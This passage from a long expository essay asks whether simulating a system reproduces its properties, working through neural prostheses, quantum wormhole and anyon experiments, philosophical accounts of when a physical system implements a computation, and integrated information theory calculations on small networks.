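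The electronic neuron does not match a living one spike for spike either. Lobster neurons fire chaotically when isolated, and so does the circuit. When Pinto and colleagues linked the circuit electrically to a living PD neuron, the two synchronized their bursts but not the spikes within each burst. When the experimenters reversed the sign of the link, the two fired alternately. Pairs of living neurons had behaved in the same way, so by this measure the circuit worked as well as another neuron, though the experimenters had to adjust the shape of its signal to suit the cell.

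The San Diego team planned to replace the lobster circuit's remaining neurons one by one, as philosophers imagine doing with a whole brain in a well-known thought experiment. The replacement would succeed if the rhythm continued. Electronic rhythms can also work in other tissue. *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord* reports that a chip stimulating two sites in a newborn rat's spinal cord produced the alternating left and right activity of walking.

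In another experiment that Prinz and colleagues describe, researchers connected a living neuron from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to two artificial neurons, one a program and the other an electronic circuit. Together, the three produced spindles, bursts of rhythmic activity that occur in the thalamus during sleep. It would be odd to say that the three neurons were asleep, because sleep is a state of a whole animal and they produced only one of its rhythms.

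### Memory prostheses

The hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, passes signals from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. A hippocampal prosthesis records the activity of neurons in CA3, uses a mathematical model to predict how neurons in CA1 should fire, and stimulates them in that pattern. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* explains that ordinary deep brain stimulation, by contrast, usually delivers the same pulses whatever the brain is doing.

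In the clearest case of replacement, described in *Memory Prosthesis*, researchers chemically damaged the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats and bridged it with a chip. The rats had learned to remember a sample and, after a delay, choose the alternative that didn't match. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the chip and less than 50 per cent without it.

In the first human trial, eight patients looked at an image and had to pick it out from several others after a delay. They did about 35 per cent better with stimulation based on a model of each patient's own hippocampus, according to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*. The same review reports that continuous high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often makes memory worse, so the pattern of stimulation seems to matter.

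In a later study, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) used fixed stimulation patterns meant to help patients remember particular kinds of image. Performance changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and image category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. The results were better in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

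These trials don't show that a device can take over from a human hippocampus. The model must be trained on activity in the patient's own CA3 and CA1, so both must still work to some extent, and the stimulation adds to what they do. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, by some of the developers, says that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus and associated memory regions. The trials also had few patients. The review of the first trial says that nobody has yet established whether the effect holds in larger groups, in other brain areas or on other tasks, and another review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls current approaches "still largely exploratory".

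### A wormhole on nine qubits

An electronic neuron needs electrodes to affect living cells. A quantum processor that simulates a quantum system can be closer to its target from the start, because its qubits can enter the same kind of state. An ordinary computer can only store numbers that describe that state.

In 2022 a team used Google's Sycamore processor to simulate a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between two regions of space. In 2016 the physicists Ping Gao, Daniel Jafferis and Aron Wall showed that in theory an object could travel through a wormhole if a pulse of negative energy kept it open. Nobody knows how to make one, but physicists have found quantum systems whose equations resemble those of a wormhole.

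The resemblance comes from *holographic duality*, a conjecture that certain quantum systems without gravity are equivalent to systems with gravity in a space with an extra dimension. Each quantity in one description has a counterpart in the other, and calculations in either give the same answers. One such system is the Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev (SYK) model, which consists of particles called Majorana fermions that interact in groups of four with random strengths. With very many fermions at a low temperature, the model has the same mathematics as a black hole in a simple two-dimensional spacetime. Two entangled copies of the model correspond to two black holes connected by a wormhole. A brief interaction between the copies corresponds to the pulse of negative energy if the interaction has the right sign.

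An SYK model with ten fermions has 210 interaction terms, too many for the processor. Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2022), in *Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor*, used machine learning to find a smaller model that gave a similar signal. It had seven fermions in each copy and only five terms, and it ran on nine qubits with 164 two-qubit operations. The paper appeared in *Nature*, with a correction in April 2025. In outline, the experiment went like this:

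1. The processor entangled a left and a right copy of the model.
2. It swapped a qubit into the left copy. This qubit was entangled with a reference qubit that stayed outside.
3. The left copy evolved until the qubit's information had spread among its fermions.
4. A brief interaction coupled the two copies.
5. The right copy evolved, and the experimenters read out a qubit from it.

They then calculated the *mutual information* between the reference qubit and the readout qubit, which is zero if the two are unrelated and grows as more information gets across. Quantum systems can also teleport information just by scrambling it, with nothing resembling a wormhole. Davis, one of the experimenters, explains in a Caltech dissertation that the sign of the interaction would not matter in that case. In the experiment, more information arrived when the sign was negative, as the wormhole description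 predicts.

The proposed mechanism is called *size winding*. As information spreads through the left copy, it becomes stored in groups of one, three or five fermions. Each group has a phase, like the angle of a clock hand, that changes steadily with the size of the group. The interaction reverses the direction of this change. Evolution in the right copy then undoes the spreading and brings the information back together.

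### The dispute over the small model

In *Comment on "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor"*, Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023) argued that the five-term model doesn't behave like the SYK model or like gravity. Unlike the SYK model's terms, its five terms all commute, meaning that they can act in any order with the same result. A system that corresponds to a black hole should *thermalise*, or settle down, after a disturbance, just as an object that falls into a black hole doesn't come back out. In the five-term model, the disturbance keeps returning. The 2022 paper had shown a quantity dying away, but that quantity was an average over all the fermions. Similarly, the average position of a row of pendulums of different lengths soon stays close to the middle, although every pendulum is still swinging.

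Kobrin and colleagues had two further objections. First, the machine-learning procedure had trained the model on one pair of fermions, and with other pairs the teleportation signal no longer resembled the SYK model's. Second, they still found size winding when they gave the five terms random coefficients. Size winding seemed common in small models whose terms commute, and it disappeared in the larger ones they examined.

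Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues replied in *Comment on "Comment on 'Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor'"* (2023) that most of this concerned situations outside the experiment. The teleportation happens at time 2.8 in the model's units, whereas the disturbance returns by about time 10. When they added a sixth term that doesn't commute with the others, the teleportation barely changed and the returns became weaker. The untrained fermions did show size winding, but some did so later, at about time 4. In the gravitational description, these would be lighter particles that take longer to cross the wormhole. Of 1,000 random versions of the model, 29 per cent did as well as the original on their best two fermions, but only 3 per cent did as well on all of them.

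The point about timing answers the first objection well, at least for the few moments the experiment covered. The random models are more of a problem, because if nearly a third of them do as well on two fermions, then size winding in two fermions is weak evidence that a model has anything to do with gravity. Jafferis and colleagues think this is irrelevant, because similar models should have similar properties. But they accept that "there always exists a non-bulk explanation" of the behaviour, meaning one that doesn't mention the space with gravity.

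Even a perfect experiment could not favour one of two descriptions that give the same answer to every question. The duality also does not imply that a tunnel would open in the laboratory, because the extra dimension belongs to the gravitational description, not to the room containing the processor. Physicists have good grounds for the equivalence only when there are very many fermions, far more than seven.

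In the experiment, some of the information in a real qubit on Sycamore left one group of qubits and reappeared in another, whether or not one calls the route a wormhole. An ordinary simulation could not do this. The state of nine qubits takes 2⁹ = 512 complex numbers to describe, so a laptop can easily calculate what should happen at each step, but no quantum information moves from one place to another in the laptop.

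### Anyons made from trapped ions

Experimenters using another quantum processor made a bolder and better-supported claim. If two identical particles in ordinary three-dimensional space swap places twice, their joint state is the same as before. This is not true of *anyons*, particle-like disturbances that can exist in two dimensions. Exchanging the simpler, Abelian kind changes only the phase of the state. Exchanging *non-Abelian* anyons can produce a measurably different state, and the result of several exchanges depends on their order. Physicists would like to use non-Abelian anyons to store information, because a record of which anyons moved around which others is hard to damage by accident.

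Non-Abelian anyons can exist only in a medium with a particular pattern of entanglement, called *non-Abelian topological order*. In *Non-Abelian Topological Order and Anyons on a Trapped-Ion Processor* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2024), Iqbal, Tantivasadakarn and colleagues report creating a state with this order in 27 qubits, each a charged atom held in place by electric fields. They call it "the first unambiguous realization" of the order. The fidelity, a measure of how close the state came to the intended one, was above 98.4 per cent per site, which compounds to about 65 per cent over all 27 sites.

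In one test, Iqbal and colleagues moved anyons along paths through space and time that formed *Borromean rings*, three loops that can't be pulled apart although no two of them are linked. Abelian anyons would be unaffected, because they respond only to links between pairs, but the experiment detected an effect. In another test, they gave the qubits the connections of a torus, a surface like that of a doughnut. Theory predicts that this type of order has 22 different states of lowest energy on a torus, and they produced all 22 by moving anyons around it.

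The best argument that the experiment created topological order, rather than simulated it, is that physicists define the order by how a system's parts are entangled, whatever kind of particle the parts are. If the ions have the right entanglement, they have the order, just as a program that produces the right ciphertext really enciphers. A laptop can store the 2²⁷ (about 134 million) numbers that describe the state, but its memory cells are not entangled with one another, so it only represents the order.

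However, the ions lack the forces that, in a material with topological order, make the ordered state the one with the lowest energy. Creating an anyon in such a material takes energy, so at low temperatures stray anyons are rare and the order lasts. The processor instead puts the ions into the state one operation at a time, and the energies that make it a "ground state" exist only in the equations. When the operations stop, noise gradually destroys the state. The small number of qubits is also a weakness, because the theory defines topological order strictly only for very large systems.

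It therefore seems right to say that Iqbal and colleagues created the entangled state and its anyons but simulated the material in which the state would be stable. Their experiment lets researchers study what happens when real anyons change places, but it does not provide a memory that protects itself. Groups with superconducting processors have since reported Fibonacci anyons, a type whose exchanges alone could carry out any quantum computation, and the same distinction applies to their experiments.

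### Measuring pain

Researchers can agree that a simulated current brings in no calcium because they agree that the dye measures calcium. Some properties have no such test. Prinz and colleagues mention a study that used a hybrid of living and simulated neurons to investigate how the spinal cord processes pain. Researchers can use electrodes to check whether the hybrid fires in the same pattern as a fully living circuit. But they have no agreed way to measure whether either circuit contains any pain, so matching patterns can't show whether replacing a neuron has added or removed any.

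A patient's report would not fully settle whether a neural prosthesis contributes to experience itself or only sends the rest of the brain the signals it needs. Suppose a future device replaces a patient's entire hippocampus, and the patient says that memories feel as vivid as ever. This would be good evidence that the device sends the right signals. But the device affects the patient's speech only through those signals, which would be the same whether or not it contributes to the experience.

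## When a physical system really has a formal structure

Some philosophers think that pain depends only on the formal structure of what happens in a brain, so anything with the same structure would also be in pain. This assumes that some physical things have a given formal structure and others don't, but it is hard to say what the difference is. A physical system *implements* an abstract computation when it carries out that computation. If every object implemented every computation, a rock would already have the formal structure of a brain, so copying that structure would be trivial.

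The natural first attempt to define implementation is the *simple mapping account*. A computation consists of abstract states and rules for which state follows which. A physical system implements it if we can assign an abstract state to each physical state so that whenever physical state p leads to p′, the abstract state for p leads to the abstract state for p′.

### A rock that runs the traffic lights

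In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object passes this test for every machine with a finite number of states and no inputs. Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A simplified version uses a rock and a set of traffic lights on a timer. The lights go from red to green to amber and back to red, spending a minute on each. The rock lies in the sun from 12:00 to 12:07, starting at 15.00 °C and warming by a hundredth of a degree every minute.

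1. Divide the time into seven minutes. The rock passes through a different range of temperatures in each, from 15.00–15.01 °C in the first to 15.06–15.07 °C in the last.
2. Write down what the lights would do over seven minutes.
3. Group the temperature ranges to match. The rock is in state R if its temperature is in the first, fourth or seventh range, in state G if it is in the second or fifth, and in state A if it is in the third or sixth.
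4. Check the transitions. During these seven minutes R is always followed by G, G by A, and A by R, just as red, green and amber follow one another.

A different grouping of the same ranges turns the rock into the controller of a washing machine that washes, rinses and then stays off:

| Minute | Rock's temperature (°C) | Traffic lights | Washing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00–15.01 | Red | Wash |
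| 2 | 15.01–15.02 | Green | Rinse |
| 3 | 15.02–15.03 | Amber | Off |
| 4 | 15.03–15.04 | Red | Off |
| 5 | 15.04–15.05 | Green | Off |
| 6 | 15.05–15.06 | Amber | Off |
| 7 | 15.06–15.07 | Red | Off |

Putnam's version works even if the rock doesn't get warmer, because it uses the rock's complete physical state. Putnam thought this state never exactly recurs, since changing gravitational and electromagnetic influences from outside always reach the rock.

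John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990, with less detail. He argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, so under the right interpretation the wall is running WordStar. Jack Copeland later made this claim precise. According to Scheutz, the proof relies on non-standard interpretations of the theory's terms.

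*Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (Chrisley, 1995) explains that if these arguments work, we learn nothing about a system from finding that it fits a computational description. Most replies add a further condition to the simple mapping account.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers's first condition is that the transitions must be reliable. A real controller would go from amber to red whatever the weather, but if a cloud had covered the sun halfway through the third minute, the rock would have cooled from A back into G. Putnam argued that each state causes the next, because someone who knew the rock's state and everything that acted on it afterwards could work out what it would do. Chalmers replies that this prediction depends on influences during the following minute, which the rock's present state doesn't determine.

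The controller must also have the right transitions for states it never enters. Suppose the lights have a fault state, flashing amber, that leads to red. No fault occurs between 12:00 and 12:07, so Putnam's construction assigns no temperature to this state and doesn't determine what would follow it.

The rock fails both tests, but Chalmers shows that it would pass with a watch and a dial attached. The watch counts the minutes since someone put the battery in. The combined object is in R in minutes 1, 4, 7 and so on, in G in minutes 2, 5, 8, and in A in minutes 3, 6, 9, regardless of clouds. The dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, provides the fault state. With the dial at 1, the minutes correspond to the same states as before. With the dial at 2, the first minute corresponds to flashing amber, the second to red, and so on. If the object had ever been in the fault state, it would then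 have gone to red.

Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every machine without inputs. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such machines have too little structure to describe a mind, since each state leads to just one other state until the sequence repeats.

A formal structure is harder for a physical system to implement if it includes inputs. Suppose the lights stay green until a pedestrian presses a button. The rock and its watch don't implement this structure, because pressing the button has no effect on them. Searle's wall doesn't implement WordStar for the same reason, since WordStar has to respond differently to different keys and the pattern in the wall doesn't depend on what anyone types.

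We can get around this too by attaching a recorder that stores the button's signal every minute. Each history of presses leaves the recorder in a different state, and we can assign to that state whatever colour the real lights would show after that history. If the object also has lamps that light up correctly, it counts as implementing the lights and any other machine with the same inputs and outputs. The same kind of grouping made the electronic logger an emulation of the thermostat. Chalmers gives the example of two programs, one that always outputs 0 and another that laboriously tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. A device that runs the first program, with a recorder and a dial attached, also implements the second.

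### Separate parts

To exclude these cases, Chalmers requires the parts of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. An abstract state is now a list of values, each stored in its own physical region, and the transitions must be right for every combination of values. The timed lights, for example, can run on two registers, x and y, with 00 for red, 01 for green and 11 for amber. With a prime again marking the next value, the rules are

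x′ = y AND NOT x, y′ = NOT x

The unused combination, 10, leads to red, so if an engineer changes x to 1 while the lights are red, the next state will be red instead of green.

This condition rules out the rock with or without its watch. Without the watch, "x is 1" would mean that the temperature is in the third or sixth range, and "y is 1" that it is in the second, third, fifth or sixth. Both depend on the same temperature, and no range in the table stands for the state in which x is 1 and y is 0. The watch has the same problem, because x and y would both depend on the same digits.

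A loophole remains for some enormous objects. If every part of an object recorded the previous state of every other part, we could again assign whatever values we liked to the records. But an object with three such parts would triple in size at each step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks even this object wouldn't implement the computation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't specify the details.

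The condition may also be too strict. Computers often move a value from one part of memory to another while running a program. In the thermostat's logger, the reading that plays the role of the relay is in a different place in the log every minute. Chalmers suggests that a looser test of independence could allow for this, although with no test at all the extra structure would be lost.

### Functions and users

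Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain physical states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between those states and not on the rest of their physics. For instance, the parts of a digital circuit respond to whether a voltage is high or low, and the same rule could govern beads or water pressure.

A rock has no parts with the function of responding to its temperature in this way, so it computes nothing. The watch has the function of counting minutes, but nothing in it has the function of treating the first, fourth and seventh minutes alike, so it implements a counter and not a set of traffic lights. This agrees with common sense better than Chalmers's result for machines without inputs. The drawback is that functions, in Piccinini's view, are contributions to the goals of organisms. A chip that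 formed by accident in space would therefore not compute until something put it to use, even if it had the same causal structure as one from a factory.

Functions may not determine which computation a device performs, either. Oron Shagrir describes a gate with two inputs and three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high as 1, it is an AND gate, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count medium as 1 as well, it is an OR gate, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. A mechanist can look at what the gate is connected to. If its output goes to a motor that starts only at high voltage, the gate functions as an AND gate in that circuit.

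In *When does a physical system compute?* (2014), Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon define computation as requiring a user, though the user doesn't have to be a person. The user has to encode a problem in a physical system, let the system change, and decode the result. The user also needs a theory of the system that is good enough to trust the answer without checking it.

To find out from the rock which colour the lights show in the fifth minute, a user would have to look up the fifth temperature range in the table. Whoever made the table had to work out the colour first, so the rock has contributed nothing to the answer. This reply explains what is wrong with Putnam's construction better than the other replies do, but it makes computation a use of a system rather than a property the system has by itself. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional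 Computation* (2015) also starts from practical use, and looks for a way to identify the machines that a system "naturally implements".

### Decoders that do the work

Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) state the complaint about the table mathematically in *Computational Dynamical Systems*. They construct a machine that only counts. Its memory holds a starting configuration for a universal computer, which can run any program, and at each step the machine adds a 1 to the end. The decoder counts the 1s, runs the universal computer for that many steps from the stored configuration, and outputs the resulting state. Every decoded state is correct, so the counter simulates a universal computer under any definition of simulation that puts no limit on decoders.

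Cotler and Rezchikov found that several earlier definitions don't limit how long a decoder can take. Their own definition requires a bound that depends on the length of the decoder's output. The counter's decoder has no such bound, because if the universal computer is stuck in one configuration, the output stays the same length while the number of 1s keeps growing, and they take longer and longer to count.

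This kind of bound doesn't help with the traffic lights, because it describes how the time grows as outputs get longer, and the lights have only three states. But Cotler and Rezchikov also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that we learn about the power of the simulating system only if the decoder is less complex than the computation. The decoder for the watch must find the remainder when the minute is divided by three, which is as much work as running the lights, and the decoder for the bare rock is a copy of the lights' timetable.

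If we limit the decoder, we can prove that some physical systems cannot carry out some computations. Suppose an encoding is *robust*, so that each abstract state corresponds to a whole region of physical states and small errors do no harm. Suppose also that the system preserves volume, as ideal frictionless systems do, so that a region of states can change shape as the system evolves but cannot shrink. To count 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, the system needs a separate region for each number, and each region must eventually move inside the next. Each region must then be at least as large as the one before it, so infinitely many of them won't fit into a finite volume. A system with only a finite volume of states therefore can't count forever or be a universal computer.

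Cotler and Rezchikov also show that no system in a large class of chaotic systems is a robust universal computer, but they construct a smooth transformation of a disc that is one. So what a system can compute depends on its dynamics, even when we can choose any reasonable encoding.

### Networks that match almost any algorithm

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face Putnam's problem in practice. They want to know which algorithm a network has learned, but its internal values aren't labeled. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment, which assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables.

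Researchers test an alignment by swapping internal values. Suppose a language model has to complete "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", where the answer is Ann. If the second sentence begins with Ann instead, the answer is Bob. A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The experimenter runs the model on both versions and copies the internal state that is supposed to hold this variable from the second run into the first. If the alignment is right, the model should now answer Bob in the first run.

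Most researchers look only for *linear* alignments, in which each variable corresponds to weighted sums of the activity of many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction almost any network can be aligned with almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that the network performs the task correctly and has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the number of possible inputs is countable, that each input produces a different pattern of activity in every layer, and that every layer can lead to any output.

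The assumption about traces gives the network the same power as the recorder on the rock. An alignment can use the trace to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select internal values that lead to that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear alignments on real models. In language models with random weights, which can't perform the task with the names, the swaps produced the algorithm's answer essentially every time. Of the four model sizes they compared, only the two largest learned the task in training, but the algorithm could be aligned with all four. Linear alignments came close to a perfect score only on the largest model after full training.

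The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a suitable alignment from a limited number of examples, or that the alignment will work on new ones. The experiments partly address this, because Sutter and colleagues scored the alignments on examples they hadn't used in training. One algorithm for a different task, which begins by copying part of the input, stayed at around 50 per cent, probably because the alignment wasn't powerful enough.

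Unlike the rock, these networks pass a test of what would happen if someone changed their internal states. Passing means little, because the alignment translates each change into a coordinated adjustment of many neurons, and the alignment itself can contain the algorithm. Chalmers's requirement that each variable occupy a separate region would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude the linear alignments that researchers find useful, since they too spread each variable over many neurons.

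Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complex an alignment may be. But their results give a reason to treat implementation as a matter of degree. As training went on, simpler alignments were enough to match the model to the algorithm, as one would expect if the model was gradually coming to implement it.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no amount of care over mappings will make computation a physical property. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, which published the paper's abstract on its website in March 2026, although the paper carries a disclaimer that its conclusions don't necessarily reflect the company's position. The argument goes roughly like this:

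1. A physical system implements a computation only through a mapping from its physical states to abstract states.
2. The abstract states are concepts, and a concept exists only in someone who has formed it from experience. For example, we form the concept of red by picking out what many experiences of red have in common.
3. Physics provides stable states but no symbols. A transistor can settle at 5 volts by itself, which Lerchner calls *discretization*. Making that voltage stand for a 1 is *alphabetization*, and this takes a *mapmaker*, a living organism that already has experiences.
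4. Only the physical *vehicle* of a computation has effects. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do so even if the symbols meant nothing. This is vehicle causality. Content causality, in which something happens because of what a state means or how it feels, is absent from the machine.
5. To *simulate* a process is to manipulate vehicles so that they track the relations between concepts. To *instantiate* it is to reproduce its own physical dynamics. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose.

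Lerchner concludes that computation can't produce consciousness, because there is no computation until a conscious mapmaker exists. An artificial system could still be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

The paper also answers the objection that a robot's symbols get their meaning from its sensors and motors. Lerchner agrees that sensors can connect symbols to things in the world, but points out that the program still works only on numbers the sensors produce, much as connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into the atmosphere. Another objection is that neural networks and analogue chips don't use symbols. Lerchner replies that a network's numbers come from a finite set that engineers chose, and that even a continuous voltage has to be interpreted once someone treats it as a readout.

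Lerchner argues against Piccinini with what he calls the *melody paradox*. A device steps through a fixed series of voltages. Under one decoding key, the series is a melody, under another it is the same melody backwards, and under a third it is a stream of share prices. The mechanism is the same in each case, so it can't determine which computation the device is performing.

### Replies to Lerchner

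The LessWrong essay *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* objects that symbol processing does change the world. A robot's program can close a gripper, just as a brain can make a hand pick up a cup. Lerchner can answer that the voltage closes the gripper, whatever the program's symbols mean. But an ion channel in a neuron also opens because of a voltage or a chemical, and neuroscientists can explain why without mentioning pain.

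Lerchner holds that pain has effects in an organism because it consists of physical processes there. A functionalist, who thinks mental states depend on causal organisation, can say the same of a computer by taking pain to consist of physical processes with a certain organisation. The distinction between vehicle and content causality doesn't favour either side unless we already know what pain consists of.

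The essay also suggests that the mapmaker could itself be a computational process in the brain, which other hardware could run. Lerchner rules this out with the second premise, which makes experience a condition for having concepts. The essay quotes Alex Bogdan's reply that this "risks deciding the issue by definition". The objection seems right. An unconscious system that sorted red things from others and used the result to guide its behaviour would lack the concept of red by Lerchner's definition, but that wouldn't show that it lacked the relevant causal structure.

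Other writers support Lerchner. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts the whole argument and adds three conditions that a mapmaker must meet. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) trace the argument's main ideas to earlier critics of computational theories of mind, including Searle, and defend it against the mechanistic account. They argue that physical facts alone don't settle where a system's boundaries lie, which of its states count as distinct, or how to interpret them. In their view, a good match between a model and a mechanism limits these choices, but someone still has to make them.

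### The computation and its label

These arguments treat several kinds of choice as one. The choice of a *label*, such as the letter on an Enigma machine's lamp, can matter to users but doesn't affect the structure.

The choice of *grouping* does affect the structure, since Shagrir's gate is an AND gate under one grouping and an OR gate under another. But the gate has both patterns of response whether or not anyone has thought of them, and an observer only chooses which one to describe. Chalmers makes the same point about computers in general, arguing that a system can implement several computations and that whether it implements any particular one is an objective question. There would be a problem only if the system implemented every computation.

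The melody paradox seems convincing partly because the device has no inputs and runs only once. One unbranching series of distinct states has the same structure as any other of the same length, which is also why Putnam could interpret a rock as a set of traffic lights. A device with inputs and separate parts is much harder to reinterpret. A key for interpreting a word processor as a share-price program would have to give the right result for every keystroke and every change to the memory. If it could do so only by running the share-price program itself, the key would be performing the computation rather than the word processor.

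Lerchner also argues that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation, and infers that the computation's causal structure comes from the mapmaker. But physical devices are insensitive to some differences too. A relay that closes at 1.5 volts stays closed at both 2.0 and 2.1, whether or not anyone is watching. This is discretization, which Lerchner accepts as a physical process. A functionalist needs only the resulting states and the causal relations between them, not the symbols a mapmaker adds.

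Bishop and Nasuto's point about boundaries is harder to answer for brains than for traffic lights, because nobody built a brain from separate registers. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, whose author also wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accepts computer models as tools for studying neural systems but questions whether those systems literally compute. Perhaps no division of the brain into parts satisfies Chalmers's conditions at the level that matters for thought. Such a discovery about brains wouldn't make computation a matter of description in other systems.

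The labels, and the choice of which structure to mention, are therefore the main things that depend on how a system is described. This removes Lerchner's general reason for thinking a program can't be conscious, but it doesn't show that one can be. The one-watt reactor and the power station have the same structure under the point-kinetics equations, but only the power station can supply a city. Chalmers calls the theory of implementation the easy half of the problem. The harder half is to show that minds depend on causal organisation and not, like the power station's output, on something the organisation leaves out.

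## Calculating the causal structure of small networks

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that a system is conscious if its parts affect one another as a single whole, and it has formulas for how strongly they do so. Someone who rejects this claim about consciousness can still use the formulas to compare the internal causal structure of a simulation with that of its target.

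### Two registers that copy each other

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2022) sets out the current version of the theory. It describes a system as a set of *units*, each with a few possible states, such as 0 and 1. The system's *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after an experimenter sets the units to a given state. In IIT nothing else about the units matters, so a unit could be a neuron, a relay or a transistor.

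The two registers that Kanai and Ma analysed are simple enough to work through by hand. With the input u fixed at 0, their rules are

x′ = y, y′ = x

so each register copies the other at every step. If x is 1 and y is 0, the next state is certain to be 01. From a randomly chosen state, the chance of reaching 01 would be only a quarter.

To test whether the registers work as one system, we make a *partition*, which means cutting connections between parts and replacing the signals with random noise. If the next state has probability p in the intact system and q after the cut, the loss is

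p log₂(p/q)

in units called *ibits*, or intrinsic bits. Cutting the connection from y to x turns the next value of x into a coin toss. The probability of 01 falls from 1 to ½, which is a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting both connections lowers it to ¼, a loss of 2 ibits. We then do the same for the past, asking how strongly the present state depends on the one before it, and keep the smaller loss. Here the two are equal, because only 01 leads to 10.

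*Small phi*, written φs, measures how hard the system is to divide. It is the loss from the partition with the smallest loss relative to its size, where size means the largest number of connections that such a partition could cut. Each of the two partitions of the registers causes a loss of 1 ibit per connection, and a tie is resolved in favor of the partition with the larger total loss, so φs is 2 ibits.

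The recoded version of the registers replaces y with z, which is 1 when x and y differ. With u at 0, its rules are

x′ = x XOR z, z′ = z

Here x has no effect on z, so a partition that cuts only the path from x to z causes no loss, and φs is zero. By IIT's standard, the recoded registers are two separate systems of one register each.

They are structurally equivalent to the originals, so structural equivalence doesn't guarantee the same φs. Interventional equivalence does if it covers every unit, because φs depends only on how the units respond when someone sets them. φs is therefore an *organisational invariant*, a property that a system keeps as long as its pattern of causal relations stays the same, whatever the system is made of. In this respect IIT resembles functionalism. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar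 to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. But IIT and functionalism disagree about which causal relations count. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), functionalists are interested in a system's abstract causal organisation, while IIT is about the actual physical interactions between its components.

### Complexes and capital Φ

A system can be hard to divide and still have little internal structure. *Capital phi*, or Φ, measures how rich that structure is. To calculate it, we take every subset of the units and work out what its present state implies about the system's previous and next states. A subset makes a *distinction* if it has a cause and an effect that don't reduce to those of its members taken separately. A *relation* connects causes and effects that involve the same units in the same states. Φ is the total integrated information of all the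 distinctions and relations.

In the two copying registers, x being 1 implies that y was 1 a step ago and will be 1 a step from now, which is a distinction worth 1 ibit. Similarly, y being 0 implies that x was 0 and will be 0, which is a second distinction worth 1 ibit. Considering the pair together adds nothing. Within each distinction, the cause and the effect overlap because they involve the same register in the same state, and this overlap is a relation worth another ibit. Φ is the sum of the two distinctions and two relations, or 4 ibits.

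Φ can grow very quickly in larger networks. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares several networks of six units in the same state. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbour, with a little noise, has a φs of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of 7.65. A network with more varied cross-connections has a Φ of 11,452, mostly because its 27 distinctions have more than 1.5 million relations.

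Several overlapping sets of units may all have a positive φs. Under IIT's *exclusion rule*, only the set with the highest value counts as a *complex*, the kind of system that can be conscious. One of the six-unit networks has a φs of 0.15, but four of its units alone have a φs of 0.27. Those four therefore form a complex and the full six do not, while the other two units form a smaller complex. The rule also applies to the *grain*, or level of detail. We could describe a brain as neurons or atoms, and in steps of milliseconds or minutes, but only the description with the highest φs counts.

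Φ depends on what the units could do as well as on what they are doing. In one network of five units, Φ is 22.26 and falls slightly when one unit is switched off. If an experimenter instead fixes that unit off so that it can't switch on again, Φ drops to 3.35, even though the same units are on in both cases.

### Three tollbooths

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also describes three networks that could each run an electronic tollbooth. Each has three units and opens the gate at the eighth coin. Each coin moves the network to the next of its eight internal states, and without a coin its state doesn't change. The three networks are structurally equivalent, but their units are connected differently, and after the first few coins they represent the count with different patterns of 0s and 1s.

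| Network | φs of all three units | Φ after one coin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ibits | 21.01 ibits |
| Second | 2 ibits | 3.64 ibits |
| Third | 0 | Splits into three complexes, each with a low Φ |

The first two networks are equally hard to divide, but the first has almost six times the Φ because it has more distinctions and relations. In the third, unit A affects units B and C, but they don't affect A, so φs is zero for the same reason as in the recoded registers. Drivers couldn't tell which network was in the booth by dropping in coins, no matter how many they used.

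### A computer made of 117 gates

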